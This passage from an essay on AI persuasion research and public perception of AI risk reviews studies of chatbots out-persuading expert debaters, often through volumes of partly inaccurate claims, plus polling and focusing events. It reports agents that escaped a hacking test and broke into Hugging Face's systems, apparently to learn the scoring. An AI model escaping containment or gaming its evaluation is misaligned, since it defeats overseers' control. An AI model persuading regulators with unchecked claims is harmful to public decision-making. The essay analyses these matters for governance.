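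Instructions also affected how persuasive the models were. Models told to use facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to draw out the listener's experiences without judgment (a technique called deep canvassing), did worse than those given the plain instruction. Giving models personal information about the listener added just 0.4 points, though many people worry that AI will tailor arguments to each voter's profile.

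Persuasive models tended to make many factual claims, and the most persuasive ones tended to be less accurate. Across all conversations, an automated fact-checker rated 81% of 466,769 claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed closely with professional fact-checkers' ratings on a sample. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment.

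However, the false claims do not seem to be what makes the chatbots persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making many claims. If so, a law against false statements by political chatbots would make them more accurate but might leave them about as persuasive, and it would not apply to the chatbot that described only the ten clean tests.

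### AI against expert persuaders

Early comparisons between AI and human persuaders gave mixed results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled the studies then available and found no consistent difference, although AI did better in conversations than in single messages after controlling for other factors. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found chatbots about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements. However, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks* tested seven newer models and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

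In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a quiz while either a human or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade them. The study randomly assigned persuaders to argue for the right or wrong answer to each question. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might be unhelpful, and both they and the human persuaders could win money. Claude was more persuasive than the humans whether it argued for right answers, which made quiz takers more accurate, or wrong ones, which made them less accurate.

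These human persuaders were not experts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited expert persuaders for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their study, funded by the British government's AI Security Institute, ran between October 2025 and May 2026 and covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 listeners.

Listeners rated their agreement with a policy, exchanged messages with a partner without knowing whether it was a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included winners of a four-round persuasion tournament and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters voted on which policies everyone would argue for, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Professional canvassers from a fundraising company took part in a later experiment.

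| Human persuaders | Shift in listeners' opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Laypeople selected by tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching test, 43 debaters returned and spent two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against the AI, see which of their old conversations had worked, and read what it would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be chance. Their deficit against the AI in the same experiment shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. No individual in any group beat the AI's average.

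The AI normally answered within a second and wrote 294 words at a time, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers then made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

This suggests that the AI won by saying more, and that its individual sentences were no more persuasive than a good debater's. Institutions such as parliamentary committees could therefore limit the length of each answer when they take evidence from an AI system, and require a pause before the next one. Such a rule would remove the AI's advantage over experts, but the AI would still be persuasive, because even when slowed it matched some of the best debaters in the world.

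In the donation study, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking with an AI or a canvasser. The canvassers came from a company that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The AI raised 21 pence more per person than a conversation on an unrelated subject, and the canvassers raised about 7 pence more. The canvassers had to work by text and the sum was small, so the result may not apply to a doorstep appeal for a monthly payment.

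### Changing opinions and getting people to act

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked whether the methods that change opinions also change what people do. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI models tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, child poverty and the right of asylum seekers to work. The researchers counted people as signing only if they entered their name and email address and submitted the form. Compared with a neutral conversation, persuasion raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

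The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not tend to win the most signatures. The correlation between opinion change and signatures was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. These are weak tests. With only eight strategies, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant, and the strategies differed little in the signatures they won, which makes any relationship harder to detect.

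Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of the eight strategies for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan exactly when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of growing commitments raised it by 20.6. Combining every strategy raised it the most, by 23.7 points.

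Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signatures came mainly from people who already had. A campaign for a new AI law could therefore use one chatbot to persuade doubters and a quite different one to get supporters to write to their representatives.

Facts work best when AI tries to change opinions, but this does not establish that AI changes opinions by a rational route and gets people to act by a non-rational one. In the contest with debaters, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners mostly could not tell which claims were false. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with the listener's sense that the partner had made things up.

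Hackenburg and colleagues offer several explanations for why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little weight, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. In both cases the listener is responding to reasons. But she may also treat the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. A long list, like a fluent manner, is a fair guide when the speaker is human, but a poor one when the speaker is a system that can produce as many facts for the opposite conclusion. The experiments cannot separate these explanations, but a listener who was given 37 claims in about 14 minutes probably did not check many of them.

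Prompting people to act by non-rational means can also serve their own ends. Someone may want a petition to succeed but never get round to signing it. If a chatbot helps her choose a time to sign, it brings her actions into line with her beliefs without giving her new evidence. The same technique could lead her step by step into a commitment she would have refused had she seen it at the start.

### Strength and reach

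A persuader's effect on an electorate is the average shift among the people it reaches multiplied by the share of the electorate it reaches. Conversations with AI shifted opinion by an average of 12.9 points on a scale of agreement, measured immediately afterward among people who later answered a follow-up survey. If 2% of voters had such a conversation, average opinion across the electorate would move by 12.9 × 0.02, or about 0.26 points. This does not mean that 0.26% of voters would switch sides, because the points measure how strongly people agree.

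Ben Tappin, who worked on several of these experiments, argues in his essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that researchers have concentrated too much on how persuasive messages are and too little on how many people receive them. Chen and colleagues measured exposure by running social media advertisements that offered people $1 to talk with a chatbot about politics. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisements, 73 (about 0.9%) held a conversation in which they wrote at least two messages. They estimate that showing the advertisements to 130 million American adults would win about 57,000 votes, or 0.04% of that audience.

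They also estimate that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per vote won, compared with $100 for video advertisements. This comparison is generous to the chatbot because it assumes that the chatbot's effect carries over to real life in full, but that only 1% of an advertisement's effect in a survey does. The 1% was the lowest answer from the 12 experts they asked. With the median answer of 14%, an advertisement would cost about $7 per vote, far less than the chatbot.

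Time reduces the effect further. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the contest with debaters, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when researchers surveyed listeners again five to ten months later. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, and they found no detectable effect on a new decision about donating. In the electorate example, using 1.9 points instead of 12.9 reduces the overall shift from 0.26 points to about 0.04.

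A temporary change in opinion can have lasting effects if the person acts on it. A signature stays on a petition after the signer loses interest, and a vote counts even if the voter changes her mind a week later. Repeated conversations might also make the change in opinion last longer, but these experiments did not test that.

Hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots every week, and some of them ask about politics. A company or government that controlled a popular assistant could quickly reach and influence many people without advertising. Most of these conversations are presumably shorter and less one-sided than a 14-minute argument for a single policy, so the experimental figures probably overstate the effect of each one.

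Many decisions about AI also depend on small groups. If all nine members of a licensing board prepare for a vote by talking with the same AI system, it reaches everyone who will vote. If it persuaded them as much as it persuades survey participants, the average shift on the board would be 50 times as large as the shift in the electorate. The real shift would probably be smaller, because board members know more than the average survey participant and have more at stake. But knowledge offers limited protection, since AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among listeners who knew more about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less.

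The conditions of the experiments also favoured AI in other ways. The researchers paid listeners to pay attention, and everyone communicated by text, which suits AI because it writes quickly. Human persuaders could not paste in prepared passages. Listeners and persuaders were strangers, whereas people often discuss politics with friends and relatives they have reason to trust. A politician with 20 years' standing in her town might be more persuasive in person than any of the debaters were by text.

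In real campaigns, listeners also hear from the other side. If two campaigns each reach 2% of voters and shift them equally far in opposite directions, the net effect is zero. But equal access to AI does not guarantee that both sides will be equally persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks* found that models were substantially more persuasive when arguing for the Democratic position than the Republican one on the two issues it tested. AI companies could also tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

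### Whether people are hard to fool

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than is commonly thought. He describes a set of mental checks called open vigilance. People compare a claim with what they already believe, examine the arguments for it, and judge whether the speaker is competent and means them well. When a claim fails these checks, they usually keep the belief they had. On this view, most mass persuasion fails, and when propaganda seems to succeed, its audience often already agreed with it.

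Evidence from ordinary campaigning supports him. Chen and colleagues cite a review of 49 field experiments, which found that campaign contact had minimal persuasive effects in American general elections. Some of the AI experiments also fit his account that people are not gullible. Facts persuaded people more than psychological techniques did, personal profiles added little, and bad logic made explanations less credible.

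Listeners' inability to spot false claims is harder to reconcile with open vigilance. Mercier could reply that people can check a claim against their existing beliefs only if they have some, and few people have any prior idea of, say, how many homes a change in planning law would add. Listeners also had little basis for judging the speaker's motives, since they often did not know that their partner had instructions to change their minds. I find this reply persuasive as a defence of the psychology, but it is not very reassuring, because people who govern advanced AI will often face claims about unfamiliar subjects from sources whose aims they cannot see.

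People may be harder to persuade if they know that an AI could be trying to persuade them. Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested this with 3,208 Americans in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. Before a political conversation with an AI, some participants read a short warning that such systems can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in their opinions by about 48%. Also telling some of them exactly which position the AI would argue for gave no detectable further protection.

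The 48% figure is an average of the percentage reductions for each topic. In points, the average reduction was about 2.1, while people who saw no warning moved by 8.4 points on average, which suggests a reduction closer to a quarter than a half. The two averages weight the topics differently, so neither is enough to establish the size of the effect. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

The warning worked, but simply labeling the chatbot as an AI did not. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, a chatbot that introduced itself as an AI was at first exactly as persuasive as one that claimed to be human. Laws that require chatbots to identify themselves may therefore do little against persuasion unless they also require chatbots to disclose whose case they are arguing.

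By the test proposed earlier, the part of the AI's influence that disappeared after the warning looks like manipulation, because it depended on listeners not thinking about how the AI chose its facts. This reading is rough, because the warning may also have led some listeners to dismiss good arguments they would have accepted after careful thought.

### What stubbornness protects, and what it costs

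The results give some support to people who refuse to change their minds when a clever system argues with them. Chance decided which answer the persuaders in the quiz experiment argued for, so they were like the cab witness who would say "Blue" whatever he had seen. A quiz taker who could not check any of their arguments would have done no worse by ignoring them.

She would also have given up the gains from honest persuasion, which made quiz takers more accurate and earned them more money. Most claims in the 2025 political experiments were accurate too. Orchinik and Rand note that conversations with AI can reduce belief in conspiracy theories, but they did not test whether their warning weakens that benefit. Participants' general trust in AI did not fall significantly, which suggests the warning was fairly specific. However, a person can trust AI in general and still dismiss a sound argument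 from it.

Repeating a message can also make some people more resistant to it. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes a study in which 845 people repeatedly saw messages about climate change and ways to limit it. Those who already distrusted scientific authority found the messages harder to understand and more tiring with repetition, and became less likely to support action. If people came to distrust AI systems in the same way, a system that kept repeating a correct warning might make them less willing to act on it.

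How readily a regulator should accept an AI's argument depends on what happens if the argument is wrong. Suppose licensing a dangerous system does 10 times as much harm as licensing a safe one does good, and refusing a licence changes nothing. If the regulator can't check the AI's argument for approval, she should accept it only if such arguments are right more than 10 times in 11, or about 91% of the time. If the AI argues instead for another month of testing, and she can't check that argument either, she can accept it on much weaker grounds, provided a month's delay does little harm.

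Stubbornness is therefore most useful against arguments for steps that are hard to reverse. A company could exploit a rule of resisting such arguments by having its AI argue for endless caution about a competitor's product, and delay does harm when the product would save lives. But a regulator can apply the rule without judging how good an argument is, which is what it is least able to judge.

Much of the persuasive effect of a conversation with an AI system fades within weeks, so an agency could forbid its officials to make a decision on the same day as a long conversation. Memory of good arguments fades too, so officials should keep a written record of the main claims and give it to someone who did not take part. That person can check the claims at their own pace and ask the other side what the AI left out.

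### Persuading people about AI itself

None of these experiments was designed to test whether AI systems can change people's views on how governments should regulate AI. The closest evidence comes from the 2026 study of political action, in which AI models urged people to sign petitions, including one against facial recognition sponsored by the civil liberties group Liberty. Hackenburg and colleagues report broadly similar results across their petitions, which suggests that AI can win support for limits on one use of AI. This is little evidence of how persuasive a chatbot would be when arguing against a law its own maker would have to obey.

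Listeners might resist such a chatbot more, because its maker's interest is obvious once they think of it, or less, because a system that seems to know a great deal about AI may come across as an expert on itself. An experiment could test these possibilities by having people discuss a licensing proposal with the same model and telling only some of them that the proposal would bind the company that built the model.

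## Fear, anger and the effect of dramatic events

Almost everyone has some feeling about AI, and that feeling influences how dangerous they think it is and what they want governments to do about it. Americans' feelings about AI were mostly negative well before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The break-in and the warnings that followed barely changed poll results, but by the end of September the president was meeting the heads of the AI companies.

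### Judging danger by feeling

People using the affect heuristic judge how risky or beneficial something is by how they feel about it. Someone who likes mobile phones will tend to rate them as both safer and more useful than someone who dislikes them. People usually see more dangerous things as less useful, but if anything danger and usefulness tend to go together, because societies ban things that are both dangerous and useless.

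*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) tested whether feeling explains this. The researchers asked 54 psychology students to rate the risks and benefits of 23 things, such as cars and chemical plants. About half of the students had only five seconds for each rating, which left little time to reason. For each item, the researchers checked whether students who thought it riskier also thought it less beneficial. The average correlation was −0.37 for the hurried students and −0.12 for the others (−1 would mean that the two ratings were exact opposites). For alcoholic drinks, it was −0.71 under time pressure and slightly positive without it.

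This was a small study, and the difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance when the researchers calculated the correlation within each student's own ratings. In a second experiment, they gave people favourable or unfavourable information about a technology such as nuclear power. People told that its benefits were high judged its risks to be lower. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated this work with more statistical power and again found a strong negative relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit. However, telling people that a technology had few benefits did not make them think it riskier.

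The heuristic gives AI companies an advantage they may not be seeking. People who enjoy using a chatbot may worry less about both that chatbot and the company's next, more capable model, although a pleasant and helpful chatbot is no evidence that the company can control its successor. *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in which perceived usefulness shaped people's views of AI more than fears about safety did. Some of those people may have reasoned soundly from experience, since a tool that has worked well for a year is probably safe for the same job. They would be mistaken only if they extended that confidence to systems they have never used.

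### Dread and unfamiliarity

The psychologist Paul Slovic spent decades studying why people fear some hazards far more than the death toll seems to justify. *Perception of Risk Posed by Extreme Events* (Slovic and Weber, 2002) describes a study in which experts and three groups of lay people ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked nuclear power first, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts ranked X-rays 7th, and the League members ranked them 22nd.

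When researchers asked the lay people to estimate annual deaths, their answers were somewhat similar to the technical estimates. But their ratings of risk depended more on other features of a hazard, whereas experts seemed to equate risk with expected annual deaths.

Slovic's group asked people to rate 81 hazards on 15 such features and used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which ratings rise and fall together. Two dimensions accounted for most of the pattern. A hazard scores high on dread if people see it as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfair in who bears the risk. It scores high on unfamiliarity, which Slovic called "unknown risk", if it is new, hard to observe, slow to show its effects and poorly understood by science. Dread matters most, and the more of it a hazard inspires, the riskier people judge the hazard to be and the more strictly they want governments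 to regulate it.

AI was not on Slovic's list, so the right-hand column of this table is a judgement and not a measurement.

| Feature | Nuclear power, as people rated it | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Uncontrollable | Users can close a chatbot, but operators have lost control of some agents |
| Consent | Involuntary | People choose to use a chatbot, but not whether a company trains a more capable model |
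| Worst case | Catastrophic and fatal | Catastrophic, with some researchers warning of extinction |
| Familiarity | Unfamiliar | Chatbots are familiar, but the newest models' abilities are not |
| Timing of harm | Delayed | Immediate for hacking, possibly delayed for other harms |

Advanced AI belongs near nuclear power on both dimensions, but everyday AI does not. *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out of work* (Lange and Rozen, 2026) reports that 40% of Americans use AI regularly. The same person can therefore think of AI as similar to a home appliance while using it and to nuclear weapons after watching the evening news. Whichever comparison she has in mind may affect her answer to a pollster a good deal.

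*Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) found Slovic's two dimensions again, but for half of the hazards it studied, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate third dimension. If AI is that kind of hazard, a good safety record might reassure people about catastrophe but leave them just as unhappy about having had no say.

Expected deaths can be a poor measure for hazards like these. A machine with a one-in-ten-million chance each year of killing all eight billion people would have an expected toll of 800 deaths a year, the same as an activity that reliably kills 800 people a year. Someone can think the machine is worse without making an arithmetical error, because she may care that nobody would be left or that the dead never agreed to the risk.

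### Why it matters whether people are afraid or angry

Fear and anger are both unpleasant, but they can have opposite effects on judgements of risk. In *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001), the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner found that fearful people gave pessimistic estimates of risk and preferred safe options. Angry people gave optimistic estimates and preferred to gamble, which made them more like happy people than fearful ones. The pattern held whether the emotion was part of a person's usual temperament or induced by the experimenters.

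Lerner and Keltner explain the difference by the beliefs that come with each emotion. Frightened people feel that events are uncertain and beyond their control, while angry people are sure of what happened and who did it, and feel able to act. *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (ScienceNOW, 2003) reports that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Americans who were mainly angry thought further attacks less likely than did those who were mainly afraid, and also wanted tougher policies.

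If this holds for AI, a frightened voter and an angry voter would want different laws, even though both call themselves "concerned". The frightened voter might favour a long delay before any powerful new model is released. The angry voter might want heavy fines for the company that caused the last accident, while thinking another accident unlikely.

Building policy on this prediction would be rash. *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments* (Lu, Efendic and Feldman, 2025) repeated three of the original experiments with 780 Americans. The results confirmed that fear and anger are linked to different levels of optimism overall, and about positive and ambiguous events. They did not confirm this for negative events, or for the preference between safe and risky options. An AI disaster is a negative event, and licensing an AI system is a choice between safe and risky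 options, so the theory has the least support in the cases where a regulator would most want to use it.

### What Americans feel about AI

The most reliable polls use probability samples, in which the pollster picks people at random instead of relying on volunteers. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), which is about AI, gives an example of how much the results can differ. In a poll of volunteers, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, while a probability sample put the figure at 3%.

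In June 2026, 52% of American adults told the Pew Research Center (2026) that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. Only 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. The figures were almost the same a year earlier, at 50%, 10% and 38%. In 2021, when Pew first asked a version of this question, only about twice as many people were more concerned as were more excited.

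The gap looks much smaller if the pollster leaves out the middle option. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 57% of respondents to an October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. A company could quote the 42%, a campaigner could quote Pew's 9%, and both would be reporting a sound survey accurately. Strong feelings in the ABC poll were mostly negative, though, with 17% calling AI "extremely" bad for society and 2% calling it extremely good.

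People also feel differently about AI in their own lives than about its wider effects. Half of the ABC respondents thought AI was good for them personally. Yet 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62% that people would lose the ability to make decisions without it. Many people apparently worry about something like cognitive surrender, at least in others.

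Extinction ranked last among the risks, with 33% rating it high. But in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released three weeks earlier, 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Two other polls covered the same fear in different words. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a survey of registered voters, and The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports one by Politico.

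| Poll, 2026 | What respondents agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico, September (The Blaze) | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Politico, September (The Blaze) | At least a significant risk | 37% |
| ABC News, October | High risk of human extinction | 33% |
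| Jain, May–June | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Politico, September (The Blaze) | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% |

The polls differ in their samples and dates as well as their wording, but the pattern makes sense because someone who thinks there is a 2% chance of extinction can be very concerned about it and still consider it unlikely. The 73% figure therefore shows that most people take the possibility seriously, but it is weak evidence of how probable they think it is.

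Answers about slowing AI down depend just as much on how the question is asked. In the Politico poll, 48% supported a pause to reduce the risks. When Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47% chose slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported a survey in which very few people wanted to stop AI completely and most wanted the United States to develop it faster than China. A politician who promised both to slow AI down and to stay ahead of China would be offering what these voters said they wanted, whether or not anyone could do both.

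People in other countries are often less worried about AI than Americans are. In a 25-country survey that Pew ran in 2025, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 50% in the United States and 16% in South Korea. People in different countries also object to different uses. Dong and Conway (2026) surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries about AI in six occupations, including doctors, judges and religious workers. They could predict differences between countries from the psychological traits people expected in each occupation and whether people thought AI could have those traits. An international agreement on AI therefore has to satisfy people who differ in how much they worry about AI and which uses they object to.

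### Whether fear of extinction crowds out other concerns

Some critics argue that warnings about extinction distract people from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a Swiss digital research initiative. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a threat to humanity, while others read about its present harms or benefits.

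People who saw the dramatic warnings remained just as concerned about present harms, and participants overall worried more about those harms than about extinction. The University of Zurich, where both researchers work, quotes Gilardi as saying that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, but it does not show whether institutions can attend to both problems. A legislature has a limited number of days in session and a newspaper has one front page, so a year of debate about extinction could delay a bill on discriminatory hiring software even if every voter cared about both. Reading a few headlines is also much less exposure than months of news coverage.

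Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot connect the threat to their own lives. Several of them work for campaigning or policy organisations, so they know the practical problem well but also have a stake in the conclusion. Their argument fits the survey that Jain describes, in which 27% of voters thought extinction likely but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

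### How an event becomes a political issue

Political scientists use the term focusing event for a sudden, visible harm or near-harm that draws public and political attention to a problem. Slovic and Weber explain why some small accidents have this effect and some large ones do not. A train crash that kills many people may cause little public alarm, because people understand trains and the crash reveals nothing new. A minor leak at a nuclear waste store may cause an uproar because people take it as a signal of worse to come.

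In 1982, somebody in Chicago killed seven people by putting cyanide into capsules of Tylenol, a painkiller. More than 125,000 print stories followed, and the maker lost over a billion dollars. Within six weeks the American government required tamper-resistant packaging for such medicines. It acted quickly partly because the deaths got attention, and partly because the remedy was cheap, obvious and acceptable to the industry. No equally simple remedy exists for AI agents that go beyond the limits set for them.

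Fear can also spread without new evidence. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of examples (the availability heuristic). In 1999, the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a self-reinforcing process based on this, which they called an availability cascade. One person voices a fear, others repeat it, and each repetition makes the danger easier to call to mind and so more believable. Some people join in because they assume that so many others must know something. Others have doubts but keep quiet to avoid looking callous or foolish.

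A simple model shows how little evidence a cascade needs. Suppose each person privately studies whether an AI system is dangerous and reaches the right answer two times in three. They announce their opinions one after another. If the first two both announce "dangerous", a third person whose own study suggested "safe" should still side with them, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Everyone after her should do the same, since each has only one study of her own to weigh against the same two opinions. If the system is in fact safe, the first two will both be wrong one time in nine, and a thousand people may then wrongly agree that it is dangerous because of those two mistakes.

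A cascade can also spread reassurance. If the first two people announce "safe", the thousand will be just as united and possibly just as wrong. A cascade is therefore a reason to ask how many people reached a view independently, but it doesn't show that the view is exaggerated. When several researchers at one company issue similar warnings, they may have seen the same evidence and discussed it with each other, so their warnings should not be counted as independent, even though the researchers know more than most outsiders.

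Public attention to a problem also fades, in what the economist Anthony Downs described in 1972 as a five-stage issue-attention cycle. A problem exists before the public notices it. A dramatic event then causes alarm and enthusiasm for solving the problem quickly. People gradually realise how much a solution would cost and who would lose by it, and many get bored, discouraged or frightened by the prospect. Finally, the issue drops out of the news, although any agencies and laws created during the alarm usually survive.

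Downs's last point is the most useful for governance, because a scare does lasting good mainly if it leaves behind an institution that keeps working after people stop being scared.

### What the summer of 2026 changed

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills escaped the test and broke into Hugging Face. Neither company knew at first what had happened. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part, apparently to find out how the test was scored.

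In September, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic publicly resigned, warning that AI could be on course to wipe out humanity. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of this happening within a decade at more than 10%, according to *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* in The Straits Times. Leading AI companies then called for slower development.

General opinion of AI hardly changed after the break-in. Roser records that in March, 55% of Americans had told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. In September, after both the break-in and the warnings, the figure was 53%. On Slovic's account, the break-in should have been a powerful signal, because it was an accident in a new and poorly understood technology and its makers had lost control.

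Reuters and Ipsos asked a similar question repeatedly from March. The share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest so far. Each poll has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the margin for the difference between two polls is about 3 × √2, or 4.2 points, and a 3-point rise could easily be chance. The timing of the rise also fits the September warnings better than the break-in, because people had already had several weeks to hear about the break-in by the August poll.

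Opinion of AI was already worsening before these events. Gallup (2026) found in a May survey that Americans had become less positive about AI after two years of becoming more positive. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll published in June, 73% were worried about the increased use of AI, compared with 68% in 2023. Anyone who compared only 2025 with late 2026 might think the break-in caused a decline that had already begun.

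These polls do not rule out a real effect. Most people already disliked AI, so fewer were left to turn against it, and a question about daily life may miss a new fear of autonomous agents. The 73% who saw a high risk of hacking in October may include many who were thinking of Hugging Face, but a single poll taken after the event cannot show what people would have answered before it.

Politicians in Washington responded more visibly than the public did. Figures as far apart as the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, an ally of President Trump, called for federal action. Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence. Trump, who had called the warnings a "hoax", rejected the idea. The House of Representatives was in recess until after the November elections. On 29 September Trump met the heads of several AI companies at the White House and announced that they had signed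 a "constitution" to police themselves. He soon created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force.

The break-in did not necessarily cause the meeting that followed it. The meeting took place almost eleven weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure but only a few weeks after the warnings and the companies' calls for a slowdown, which suggests that the warnings were the more immediate cause. The break-in may still have contributed indirectly, by alarming people inside the industry who then alarmed everyone else. A focusing event can work this way even if most voters never hear the details. The approaching elections gave politicians another reason to be seen doing something.

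So far, the alarm has led more readily to a task force and a promise by companies to police themselves than to a binding law. This is roughly what Downs would expect during the enthusiastic stage, before anyone has had to make sacrifices. The promise also requires the least from everyone involved, so it is easy to obtain and to forget a few months later.

### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

In March 1979, a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation, and most studies have found no clear effect on the health of people nearby, but many people blame it for ending the construction of nuclear plants in the United States.

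American utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors several years before the accident, as building costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected. The accident worsened the industry's decline by bringing stricter rules, delays and public opposition.

The accident's effect on safety institutions is easier to trace. A presidential commission investigated it and criticised both the operator and the regulator. Before the end of 1979, the utilities had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants and compares their performance. The commission had recommended a body of this kind, and the industry cited the accident as its reason for creating one, so the evidence for the link goes beyond timing.

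The institute is also a useful comparison for the AI companies' promise to police themselves. The political scientist Joseph Rees argued in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that it worked because every utility knew that one more accident anywhere could ruin them all. A government regulator also backed it and could shut down a plant that ignored the institute's advice. AI companies may have the same shared interest in avoiding a disaster, but they compete far more fiercely than utilities with local monopolies did, and no such regulator backs their promise.

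The effect of a dramatic event on policy depends heavily on the country reacting to it. After the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986, radioactive material drifted over much of Europe. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum the following year, and by 1990 Italy had closed its reactors. Neighbouring France kept its reactors and went on building more.

The Soviet Union kept the Chernobyl accident secret until Swedish monitors detected the radiation. Within five months of the accident, governments had adopted a treaty that obliges countries to notify others of nuclear accidents that could affect them. Rival states could accept it because each wanted to hear of the others' accidents and none had to give up a reactor. An agreement to report serious AI incidents would appeal to them for the same reasons, and the best time to reach one may be when governments are alarmed.

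### Whether to shield policy from fear

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein argues that strong emotion makes people focus on the worst outcome and ignore how unlikely it is, which he calls probability neglect. A government that follows public fear will spend heavily on vivid dangers and neglect less dramatic ones that kill more people. He wants officials to deliberate, consult experts and compare costs with benefits, so that they respond to citizens' informed values rather than to momentary panic.

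The legal scholar Dan Kahan objects that this treats emotion as a mere disturbance of judgement, when emotions in fact express what people value. A person who is outraged that a company exposed her to danger without asking is judging how the company treated her, and her outrage may be justified even if the danger was small. In Kahan's view, an expert who corrects for her "overreaction" replaces her values with his own without saying so. The philosopher Sabine Roeser argues similarly that emotions such as sympathy and indignation help people notice moral features of a risk, including unfairness and lack of consent. She accepts that emotions can mislead, but wants people to examine them rather than exclude them.

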